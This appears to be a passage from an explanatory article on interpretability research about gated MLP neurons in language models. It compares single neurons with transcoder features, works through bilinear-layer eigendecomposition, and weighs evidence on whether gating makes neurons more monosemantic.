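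For gated neurons, RelP also halves the gradients so that the contributions of x_gate and x_in add up to the activation. For example, if the fixed number is 1, x_gate is 3 and x_in is 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 3·2 = 6 for x_gate and 2·3 = 6 for x_in, a total of 12. Halving the gradients reduces each contribution to 3, and the total to 6.

These small circuits don't require monosemantic neurons. The neuron for English plurals and Spanish verbs can work in an agreement circuit because the test sentences contain no Spanish. Fixing the other neurons at their averages also makes the task easier, since they still supply whatever the sentences have in common, and the circuit has to account only for the difference between singular and plural.

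Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the Instruct version of the same model. For this question, they found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Strengthening or suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state.

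On most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good causal evidence that single neurons can have an understandable role, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is understandable, because the 23 neurons were chosen by hand and most of the 257 remain unexplained.

### Keeping the strongest neurons after training

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons as a replacement for transcoders. They split each neuron by sign and kept only the k strongest units in a layer, usually 32 to 128. Unlike in the top-k language models described earlier, they applied this selection after the models had been trained normally.

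Simply discarding the other neurons worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the error in the layer's output was larger than the output's variance. Shabalin and Piotrowski repaired much of the damage by training a linear map on the output of the remaining neurons. The model's predictions were then closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn has little effect on the model's behaviour. However, the comparison may favour neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to preserve the predictions, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reproduce a layer's output.

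They then looked for transcoder features that were nearly copies of neurons. They counted a match when a feature's input and output directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding direction of the same neuron. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because in Gemma 3 4B the most similar of 10,240 neurons would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with a random direction.

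The table gives results for a layer two thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, using the 0.6 cutoff.

| Model | Share of transcoder features that match a neuron | Share of feature activations from these features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The matching features are a minority, but they fire much more often than the others. The claim that they produce over half of the activity in late layers depends on the cutoff and the transcoder. With a cutoff of 0.7, their share averaged over the second half of each model's layers was above half for seven of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share was 14%, in Qwen 3 1.7B. Matches were usually less common in early layers.

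Some of the matching features have clear causal effects. An earlier study traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero cut accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that affect the same part of the layer's output, most of which closely match these neurons. Removing the features' contributions cut accuracy to 31%.

Copying a layer's most active neurons is an obvious way for a transcoder to reduce its error. Matches between its features and those neurons therefore show that the neurons are important for reproducing the layer, but not that each has one meaning. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a matching feature typically fired only about a third as often as its neuron did after top-k selection, so the feature covered only some of the contexts that activate the neuron.

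Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that features that match neurons are the most trustworthy, because they reappear when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start. In their top-k transcoders, more than half of the recurring features matched neurons in most cases. The result was different for JumpReLU transcoders, which set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. One of these had about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 that matched neurons. Transcoders can therefore learn many stable features that don't correspond to single neurons.

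### Where transcoder features are clearer

To measure interpretability, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a new passage belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the passages all came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations above the top-k cutoff.

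A polysemantic neuron can still score well on this test. If five of a neuron's ten passages are in German and the other five are recipes, the judge can correctly assign a new recipe to it. The test measures whether two units are easy to tell apart, so the similar scores for strong activations don't show that the neurons are monosemantic. The lower scores for weaker activations suggest that many neurons lack a recognizable theme over their full range, which fits Elhage and colleagues' later doubts about judging neurons by their strongest examples.

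The gap is larger for rare, specific features. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski found the single unit in the first six layers that best detected the pair. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit.

| Model and units | Strongest example contains the word pair |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
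| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The Gemma 3 neurons did contain the information, since a probe using eight neurons from one layer ranked a real example of the pair above a near miss about 98% to 99% of the time. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers represent compound terms through combinations of polysemantic neurons. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons per layer, so its better result fits the idea that width helps, although it also differs from the other models in other respects.

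On 113 classification tasks covering broader concepts such as sentiment, programming languages and factual knowledge, the best single neuron was on average more accurate than the best single transcoder feature in all nine comparisons. The transcoder's advantage therefore seems greatest for narrow features that would each need their own neuron.

A smaller example shows the same problem in a later layer. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons and none specific to the colour. Transcoder features, which combined two to four neurons, did isolate "red".

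### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer removes the nonlinear function from the gate, leaving the product x_gate · x_in. Individual neurons are no easier to understand because, as the first table shows, all four sign combinations now produce strong activations, and reversing the sign of the whole input leaves the activation unchanged. But researchers can analyse the layer directly from its weights, without relying on neurons.

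Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. Choose one output of the layer, such as its score for the digit 5. Each neuron contributes a product of two weighted sums of the input, so the whole score has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. Any such matrix can be rewritten in terms of its eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i, which gives

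score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v_i is a pattern in the input that raises the score if λ_i is positive and lowers it if λ_i is negative. The patterns are at right angles and don't interact, so a researcher can study them one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalues. For a single neuron that computes x₁x₂, the two patterns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the same split as an approximation for SwiGLU neurons.

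In image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The main patterns for 5 included its top stroke in two positions and its lower curve. Keeping only a handful of patterns reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top pattern was similar between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This consistency is an advantage because networks trained from different starting points can learn quite different neurons.

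The patterns aren't always clean. Without regularization, some focused on stray pixels at the edge of the image, though adding noise during training made them more readable. Squaring also gives a pattern and its exact opposite the same effect, so one term can respond to two different kinds of input.

In language models, Pearce and colleagues still relied on sparse autoencoders to identify the features entering and leaving a layer, and then used the weights to show how the layer combines them. They found, for example, a small circuit that reverses the expected sentiment after "not". Bilinear layers performed nearly as well as SwiGLU, reaching the same loss with equal training time and a slightly higher loss with equal data.

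### Whether gating deserves the credit

The 2026 results weaken the case for dismissing neurons just because they are polysemantic. A neuron can help explain a behaviour if its other meanings don't arise in that context, and researchers can use it without training a second network. But a label learned in one setting may still not hold in another. For example, someone who monitored the "plural subject" neuron in English text might misread it in Spanish.

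Arora and colleagues speculate that gating lets a layer hold more features while keeping its activations sparse. This is possible, but neither they nor Shabalin and Piotrowski tested it, since both groups studied only gated models. The low scores for GPT-2 neurons aren't a fair comparison, because that study used a different model and asked for one description of each neuron's full behaviour. Much of the apparent progress could come from better attribution methods and from using pre-output activations.

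Counting neurons fairly is also difficult. A gated neuron has three weight vectors and an ordinary one has two, so a gated layer with the same number of parameters has two thirds as many neurons. If a gated neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate units, the gated layer instead has four thirds as many units. Part of any benefit from gating could therefore come from having more units.

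The most direct test of gating comes from Abedsoltan and colleagues, who also trained their small networks on clustered data with ReGLU and SwiGLU. Of the neurons that mattered, about 42% were monosemantic with ReGLU and 41% with SwiGLU, compared with 10% with ReLU and 36% with GELU. Adding a gate to ReLU therefore raised the share greatly, while SwiGLU's share was only slightly higher than GELU's. The gated networks had fewer monosemantic neurons in total than their ungated counterparts (about 170 with ReGLU and 100 with SwiGLU) because fewer of their neurons mattered.

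The measure of monosemanticity also favours gated neurons, because it squares each activation. If two clusters produce pre-activations of 2 and 1 in a ReLU neuron, its activations are also 2 and 1, and the first cluster supplies 80% of the activation energy. If both pre-activations of a ReGLU neuron take those values, its activations are 4 and 1, and the first cluster's share is 94%. Squaring also hides the sign, so a neuron with activations of 10 for one cluster and −5 for another would pass the 50% cutoff, even though each sign has a different meaning.
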